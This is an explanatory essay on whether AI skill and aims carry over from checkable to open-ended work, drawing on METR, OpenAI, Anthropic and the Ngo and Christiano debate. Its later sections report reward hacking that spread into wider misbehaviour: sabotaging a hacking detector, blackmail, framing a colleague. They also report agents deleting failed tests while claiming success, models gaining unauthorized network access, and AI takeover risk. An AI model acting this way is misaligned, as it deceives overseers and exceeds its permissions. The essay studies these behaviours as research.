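METR writes its tasks for testing, but OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how OpenAI measured its agents on work that its researchers wanted done. An AI classifier reads the record of each task, estimates how long a person would have taken and decides whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which is sensible but probably removes many of the most open-ended requests, such as "suggest a better direction for this project".

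In November, a second OpenAI report with the same main title updated the figures to October. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results for tasks that agents completed without human help, shown in the first two rows of the table. The other two rows come from a rough calculation that fits METR's curve to those results, treating the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

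| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50 percent horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80 percent horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50 percent horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, but the 80 percent horizon barely changed. Agents became much better at long tasks but still failed too many short ones to be reliable. Two data points per month are too few for precise figures, but they help explain a disagreement about how fast AI is improving.

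The author and investor Ramez Naam thinks popular forecasts greatly exaggerate how much skill carries over from checkable to open-ended work. Faisal reports estimates of the 80 percent horizon on real work of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Naam calculates that extrapolations of METR's results give horizons 33 and 41 times as long for comparable models, and he says the gap is widening.

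Naam's choice of 80 percent makes the gap look especially large. Suppose a quarter of the requests at a company are impossible, or too vague for anyone to complete without asking a question. Even a perfect worker would then succeed at most 75 percent of the time, and so would have no 80 percent horizon. Naam's critics have raised the problem of impossible tasks, and he responds to it in an addendum. At 50 percent, the gap between METR's 27 hours and the 2 hours 13 minutes implied above is still about 12-fold, and at least some of it must come from the vagueness and missing context of real work.

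Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. If success depended only on how easily work can be checked, we would expect the opposite, because engineers can test and time such code, much as AlphaDev's developers timed sorting programs, while monitoring a training run takes some judgment about which unusual readings matter. The coding tasks may have been longer, or may have depended more on knowledge of OpenAI's own systems.

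Agents also relied on people for direction. Over half of the successful 4-to-8-hour tasks in the September report involved at least one human intervention. Very little of the text that agents produced was high-level planning, and people still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue. This could mean that agents are bad at such decisions, or only that researchers haven't tried letting agents make them.

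### Freelance projects that people grade

*Remote Labor Index* (Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) offers the best evidence that models can improve quickly without a checker. It contains 240 real projects collected from freelancers, in fields such as architecture, video animation, game development and data analysis. Each project includes the client's brief, any files the client supplied and the work the freelancer delivered.

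An AI agent gets the same brief and files as the freelancer. Three human graders then compare the two pieces of work and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's as at least equally good. For an animated advertisement, they watch both versions and consider whether the client would be satisfied. They judge the work as a whole rather than scoring separate criteria on a rubric.

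In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. On 9 November 2026, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic reported results of 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

An increase from 2.5 to 41.3 percent in 13 months is hard to reconcile with the view that AI can improve only on tasks that a program can score. But it doesn't prove that skill carries over from those tasks, because nobody outside the companies knows how much they trained their models on similar projects with human or AI judges. Some of the early failures were also fairly mechanical, such as corrupt or missing files, and better coding and computer use would fix many of those even if the models' taste didn't improve.

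The projects are also much less open-ended than running a company. Each has a written brief, a finished product and a professional's version for comparison. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that required discussion with the client. A grader can judge an animation in minutes.

### Code that passes tests and code that people accept

Programming allows a more direct comparison, because a program and a person can score the same piece of work. In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two open-source software projects. Its code passed the projects' own tests 38 percent of the time. METR's reviewers then checked whether a maintainer, one of the people responsible for a project, could accept the code as it stood, and found that none of it was good enough.

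The core of the code often worked, but the code lacked documentation or tests of its own, or was needlessly hard to read. METR estimated that a person would need 20 to 30 minutes to fix a typical piece that had passed. That was about a third of the time an experienced developer would have taken to do the whole task, so the agent's work could still be useful.

METR followed this up with *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). SWE-bench is a standard benchmark of real software problems, and a PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project. Four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes, along with human-written changes that the projects had accepted, without being told which were which. The human changes let METR adjust for how often maintainers reject good work. After that adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that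 passed the benchmark's tests.

The share of changes that maintainers accepted also seemed to rise more slowly than the test scores, though METR considered this finding shakier. The agents came from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better. The tested agents also had no chance to respond to criticism, as a human contributor normally would. They might have fixed many of the rejected changes after a single round of comments.

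Even so, the gap appeared within programming, where models have had more exactly scored practice than in almost any other field. Skill at passing tests did not fully carry over to writing code that a maintainer wants, even though those two tasks are much more alike than coding and managing a bakery.

### A lasting gap or a lag

One view is that the gap will last because open-ended work lacks the necessary feedback. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* sets out a version of this argument that is common among researchers. Choosing good research directions, the argument goes, has extremely long feedback loops. Even expert reviewers often can't tell how important an idea will be, and only its effect on the world over several years can settle the matter. AI judges and simulated research projects therefore won't be an adequate substitute for real-world results. Karpathy's conditions for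 practice also suggest that the gap will last, since nobody can restart a research career and try it a thousand times.

*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research organization Epoch AI, examined four measures of AI ability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. Models that reason at length before answering improved two to three times as fast as other models. But the three measures concentrate on mathematics and programming, which companies had targeted and where a computer can easily check the answers. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

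Epoch AI found no acceleration on the fourth measure, WeirdML, even though a program scores the results exactly. WeirdML is a set of unusual machine-learning problems on which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training hasn't focused on working under such tight limits, though it also had only about a year of data on models from before the change. If this explanation is right, the gains from training didn't carry over even to an exactly scored task close to what the models had practised.

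The other reading is that open-ended skill lags behind skill at checkable work but will follow it. Scores on the Remote Labor Index and OpenAI's research tasks, and METR's ratings of evaluation designs, all improved substantially within about a year. An optimist can reasonably ask why a lack of feedback would stop further progress when it didn't prevent this much.

The rates suggest something between the two. If METR's 27-hour horizon and OpenAI's implied horizon of 2 hours 13 minutes both doubled every 3.6 months, real research tasks would stay about 13 months behind. But OpenAI's implied horizon doubled only about every five months. If both trends continued for another year, METR's figure would grow 10-fold and OpenAI's about 5-fold. The 12-fold gap would become roughly 24-fold, even though a company would see very rapid improvement that year. The two horizons come from different models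 and different kinds of task, so this only illustrates how a gap can widen while both horizons grow.

Results from inside Anthropic could help, because AI research includes a lot of open-ended work. Newsroom America describes a METR study suggesting that AI may have doubled the pace of AI progress there. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so outsiders can't tell how much of any speed-up came from faster coding and how much from better decisions about what to try.

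Missing feedback may also not be the main cause of the gap. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* used records of agents' attempts at METR's tasks to test several possible explanations for why agents are so much better at some tasks than others, and found little or no support for any of them. The author attributes this mostly to limits in the method and data, but also became more doubtful that simple, measurable task properties can explain the pattern. Real tasks tend to be hard to check, vague, unfamiliar and dependent on private context, and these properties are difficult to separate.

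For the optimistic inference, how the gap closes matters as much as whether it closes. If a model trained on proofs and code becomes good at managing a company with little further training, developers can avoid optimizing it against a bad measure of management. But if it needs months of training against a learned judge, the problems that Gao and colleagues measured return. The Bhaskar experiment suggests that some training against a judge helps, and companies already use such training widely. So far, there is much stronger evidence that models have improved at open-ended work than that exact scores alone produced the improvement.

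### Bad work and wrong objectives

A model may do open-ended work badly either because it lacks skill or because it is pursuing the wrong objective. Suppose two AI systems each recommend that a bakery open a shop in a town whose main factory is about to close, and the owner would lose the same amount of money by following either recommendation. One system had no information about the closure. The other had the information but left it out because people had given higher ratings to cheerful plans.

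Greater skill has opposite effects on the two systems. It would help the first find the news about the factory and recommend a different town, and the second write a more persuasive plan. The shopkeeper in Project Vend mostly resembled the first system, since it gave away stock and got its sums wrong, while some models in Vending-Bench lied to suppliers and made money.

The owner can sometimes tell whether the system lacked the knowledge or failed to use it by asking it, in a separate conversation, to list everything that could go wrong with the plan. If it immediately lists the factory, it had the knowledge and didn't use it. If it doesn't, she learns less, because the system may lack the knowledge or may be omitting the factory to stay consistent with its earlier answer.

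METR's rejected code could belong to either category. The agents may not have been able to tell what a maintainer would want, or they may have known but been trained in a way that rewarded passing tests and gave them no reason to write documentation. A simple experiment would be to ask for code that a maintainer would accept and see how much the gap shrinks, because the part that disappears would not have been due to a lack of skill.

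Weak skill also provides some protection. An agent that can't plan a year ahead can't carry out a harmful year-long plan, whatever its objective. AI's harmless record in open-ended work is therefore partly due to incompetence, and that part of the record will become less informative as scores such as the Remote Labor Index rise.

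## Whether the intended aims carry over as well

If ordinary words can convey a goal to a language model, perhaps nobody needs an exact objective. The bakery owner can write "run the shops well, the way I would", and that will be enough for a good model to rule out cheating her suppliers. A current model planning a week's meals would not need the rule against 500 gallons of vinegar that George Dantzig's computer needed.

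This is the strongest objection to the reply. Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, made a version of it before ChatGPT existed. He argued that the more general a system's abilities are, the easier it should be to train on a vague target, much as people can follow vague instructions after seeing very few examples.

Understanding a goal differs from being trained to pursue it. A mattress salesman on commission may know that a customer would sleep better on the cheaper model but earn more by selling the expensive one.

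Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,000 tasks, and people rate each result. On 980 of them, the raters prefer what the person giving the instruction meant. On the other 20, they prefer something that only looks right. A model that aims to do what people mean gets the top rating 980 times, while a model that aims for high ratings gets it 1,000 times. The two behave identically on the 980 tasks, so training rewards them equally there, but on the other 20 it rewards the model with the wrong aim more. Understanding people better doesn't solve this, because the model that aims for high ratings also uses that understanding.

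Twenty tasks may not be enough to change a model that already tends to do what people mean. Clear instructions also matter a lot, as they did in ImpossibleBench. So the objection weakens the reply. An owner can now state an open-ended goal, which she couldn't do with AlphaGo, but she still can't be sure that training has given the model that goal.

### Machines that stay uncertain about the objective

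Russell would deal with this by changing what the machine maximizes. He proposes an assistance game, in which a robot tries to maximize a person's reward but only the person knows what that reward is. The robot starts with a probability for each thing the person might want, then updates those probabilities as it watches her choices and hears her requests. It treats an instruction as evidence about the objective, whereas a standard machine treats it as the objective itself.

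For example, an AI system might be deciding whether to sign a lease on a shop in the next town for a bakery owner. It estimates that the lease is equally likely to be worth $10,000 to her or to leave her the equivalent of $6,000 worse off, depending on how much she would hate the extra driving. Signing at once is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 6,000, or $2,000 on average, and dropping the idea is worth nothing. If the system asks first, she will approve the lease only if she wants it, so asking is worth 0.5 × 10,000, or $5,000 on average.

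The same reasoning applies to any action. If u is the action's value to her and E is the average over everything the system thinks possible, then

E[max(u, 0)] ≥ max(E[u], 0)

The left side is the value of letting her decide, and the right side is the value of the better option, acting or not acting, if the system decides without her. A system that reasons this way never expects to lose by letting her stop it, which is why Russell says such a machine has no incentive to prevent people from switching it off. He adds that it will generally avoid changing things whose value to people it doesn't know. Even a machine that knows nothing about someone's preferences will try to give her more choices.

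The example assumes that the owner knows what she wants. If she answers wrongly a fraction e of the time, asking is worth 5,000 − 8,000e dollars. When e is above 37.5 percent, that is less than the $2,000 from signing at once. If the system is 99 percent sure that she would like the lease, the error rate above which it expects to do better by signing without asking falls to about 0.6 percent. That is fine if its confidence is justified, but the system may be overconfident.

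Russell also reports that a robot in such a game has a value to people of at least zero, under certain assumptions about its starting probabilities. One of these assumptions concerns what the robot considers possible. If it assigns zero probability to its owner caring how it treats suppliers, it can't learn that she does from anything she says.

He acknowledges that some problems are unsolved. People often act against their own preferences, so a machine that assumed a losing chess player was perfectly rational might conclude that she wanted to lose. A company's actions affect many people with conflicting wishes. Preferences also change, and a machine might gradually shift them toward ones that are easier to satisfy. For example, the bakery's system could make its owner happier by persuading her that she never cared much about good bread.

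Language models present a more immediate difficulty. In the theory, the robot maximizes the person's reward by assumption, but a developer has to train a neural network to have that aim, and the training data still contains the raters' 20 mistakes. A model may learn to ask polite questions before signing a lease because people rate such questions highly, not because it is uncertain about what the owner wants.

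### Ngo and Christiano on what training carries forward

Ngo and Christiano debated this online two years after Christiano published *What failure looks like*. Ngo argued that developers can't do much trial-and-error training on tasks that take a year, because the results arrive too slowly. He thought they would probably teach systems to reason well on tasks with quick feedback, and that the systems would then apply that understanding to longer tasks. If so, he saw little reason to expect the systems to strongly favour whatever is easy to measure. Someone starting an unfamiliar job can quickly learn sophisticated concepts from spoken instructions and pursue those, without fixating on whatever the employer measures.

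Christiano agreed that systems might learn to handle longer tasks this way, but he argued that this doesn't imply they would learn to pursue things that nobody can measure. A system trained to get high ratings for a week's work might, given a year, plan for high ratings at the end of the year. Its planning would have generalized to the longer task, but its aim would still be something measurable.

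Ngo answered that lengthening a task usually makes it a different task. Reducing reported crime over the next 100 minutes has almost nothing in common with reducing it over the next ten years, so an aim specific to crime reports couldn't carry over in any recognizable form. A general disposition to follow instructions could carry over, and a developer can reinforce it with a huge variety of examples.

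Christiano thought another disposition was just as general, namely doing whatever the person giving the instructions would rate highly. It also earns at least as much reward in training, as in the example of the 1,000 tasks.

Ngo's best response was that a system may learn to do what people ask before it learns to fool them. It reads the instructions on every task but may never see the ratings. Early in training it is also bad at fooling people, so trying to do what they ask is the only approach that works. By the time it could fool them, its basic motives might already be in place. Christiano replied that models already seemed to respond to quirks in how people labelled and evaluated their work.

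They also disagreed about how much protection careful evaluation gives. Ngo distinguished feedback that is easy enough to collect for training from checks on a system already in use, which can take much more work. Thousands of researchers might spend years studying the effects of an important AI system. If nobody trained the system on those studies, it would have had no practice at gaming them.

Christiano expected the two kinds of feedback to end up closer together. Developers look for training methods that produce good results on the expensive checks, and he thought collecting 10,000 historical examples of one-year plans was quite realistic. He also pointed out that a one-month task is more than a million times as long as a one-second task, while a two-year task is only 24 times as long as a one-month task. A system that had managed the first jump might well manage the second with its aim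 unchanged. Even the best evaluation would not reliably distinguish a system that aims to succeed from one that aims to look successful, because both can produce excellent results for a year.

By the end, Ngo was more sympathetic to Christiano's argument than at the start, but had no strong opinion about how likely the bad outcome was. Christiano was less pessimistic than his side of the exchange suggests, putting the chance of a good generalization, if people really tried, at at least 25 or 50 percent and at most 50 or 75 percent. They agreed that everything depended on which aims training tends to produce, and neither had an experiment that could settle it.

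### Cheating in training and misbehaviour elsewhere

In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (Anthropic, November 2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a language model information about ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks where those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat. It also became misaligned, meaning it pursued aims its developers did not intend, in situations unrelated to passing tests. When the researchers asked it to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the tool 12 percent of the time.

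Further training on ordinary conversations made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. The most reliable remedy, and a much simpler one, was to tell the model in its training instructions that reward hacking was acceptable. The model still cheated on nearly every task, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 percent.

The technique is called inoculation prompting. It works a little like telling children that a card game is all about bluffing, so that they bluff without concluding that they are liars.

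In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) repeated the experiment on Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. They used 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so the model could pass only by cheating, for example by ending the program before the tests ran. They then put the model in invented scenarios. In one, it could blackmail someone to stop a company from installing a system that would detect misaligned AI. In another, it worked as a trading assistant and could frame a human colleague for a legal violation, which would lead the firm to expand the AI's role. The overall score averages ten measures of this kind, and a higher score is worse.

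| Training | Cheated on tests | Wider misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitable tests | Yes | 0.25 to 0.36 in separate runs |
| Exploitable tests, with permission to cheat | Yes | About the same as models that never learned to cheat |
| Documents approving of cheating, then exploitable tests | Yes | 0.37 to 0.55 in separate runs |

When Jose and Stastny fixed the tests so that the cheats no longer worked, training did not produce the wider misbehaviour. A score that a model can't cheat may therefore protect the model's aims on other tasks as well as its work on the task it is trained on, a benefit that Go could not have revealed. But the tests for large programming tasks can often be cheated, so training a model on code may not produce a trustworthy manager.

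The documents in the table's last row were meant to give the model permission in advance. Before the coding tasks, Jose and Stastny trained it on about 56,000 invented articles that presented reward hacking as useful because it helps developers find flaws. The model seemed convinced. It defended the idea when questioned and in debate, and approved of its own cheating. But after learning to cheat, it behaved worse than a model that had never read the articles. Asking a model what it believes is therefore a poor way to predict which aims it will take from later training. The bakery owner would make the same mistake if she trusted a system because it described her values well.

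The models seem to have learned something broader from cheating, closer to a character than to an aim. Neither side of the earlier exchange quite predicted this, since framing a colleague neither follows anyone's instructions nor earns a high rating. Ngo was right that the instructions shape what a model learns, since one added statement changed the outcome while the cheating and its reward stayed the same. Christiano's warning about generalization also held up, because flaws in a measurable score affected behaviour the score didn't cover.

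The experiments were artificial in ways that probably strengthened the effect. The researchers told the models how to cheat, and in the replication honest work could not pass the altered tests. AI models also judged most of the replication's results. The remedy is uncertain too. A different replication, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting on the models it tested. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common remedies can hide the problem, so that misbehaviour appears only in particular contexts.

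### How current assistants behave

Outside such experiments, AI assistants mostly do what people intend. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote that most current language models seemed pretty well aligned to him. If he had to choose between what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection and what a typical person would want, he thought he would probably pick Claude's. He was still very worried about future models.

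Zhang's study of real coding sessions supports a fairly favourable view, since severe misconduct was rare. Some agents, though, added code to a project's main version without authorization, or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. One deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported with a tick that it had converted the tests.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a much larger search. In four incidents, Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computers during security tests. The models were told they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error connected them to the real internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

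The result is less reassuring than that total suggests. The first stage of the search looked for signs of internet access and flagged only 9.2 million transcripts, about 2 percent, for Claude to review. It would have missed a model that wrote a misleading business plan without showing such signs. The four incidents are also ambiguous evidence about aims, because a model that believed it was in a simulation may have thought it was doing exactly what it was instructed to do.

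Good behaviour in tests is harder to interpret if models can detect when they are being tested. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, quotes Christiano as saying that AI systems can recognize tests and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants. He had described this blind spot to Ngo, but it doesn't account for the behaviour in the coding sessions, which were real work rather than tests.

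Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) combines evidence of this sort to argue that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. One part of the argument is that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities, meaning that they couldn't do much harm unnoticed. Another is that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour would probably have been discovered already. Anthropic also expects its monitoring and other safeguards to stop much of the harm that a misaligned model might attempt.

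METR's researchers assessed the argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if it existed.

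The review was fairly light and was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

METR's reasoning matters more here than its verdict. Good aims could keep the risk low as models improve, but the protection that comes from weak skill will fade. If a bakery owner is unworried about her new manager because he can't yet sign cheques, she should reconsider whether she trusts him before letting him sign them.

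### Christiano's 2026 warning

Christiano has become much more alarmed about how soon this could matter. In November 2026 he opened the Hinton Lectures, a public series in Toronto, by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems would be pursuing goals and making the important decisions on Earth, and people who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible.

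His reason is close to the one he gave Ngo. Training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and Field's (2026) *'Sock puppets'* reports his concern that they are learning to game the grading. But he now expects systems strong enough to act on such aims very soon. In Patel's (2026) interview *Paul Christiano*, he put the risk of a takeover in the next year closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent. He also gave about a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, developers would build superintelligence (AI much better than people at almost everything) within that year.

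According to Patel's summary, Christiano thinks that fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models. He doesn't give any single current approach better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. Part of the hope is that AI systems will find a solution themselves during the period of rapid progress.

Christiano helped invent the standard method of training models on human preferences and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, so he knows the technology well and has no obvious reason to exaggerate its dangers. But his figures are personal judgements that combine a forecast about the speed of progress with a view about what training does to a model's aims. Someone who shared his view about aims but expected slower progress could put the risk over three years far lower.
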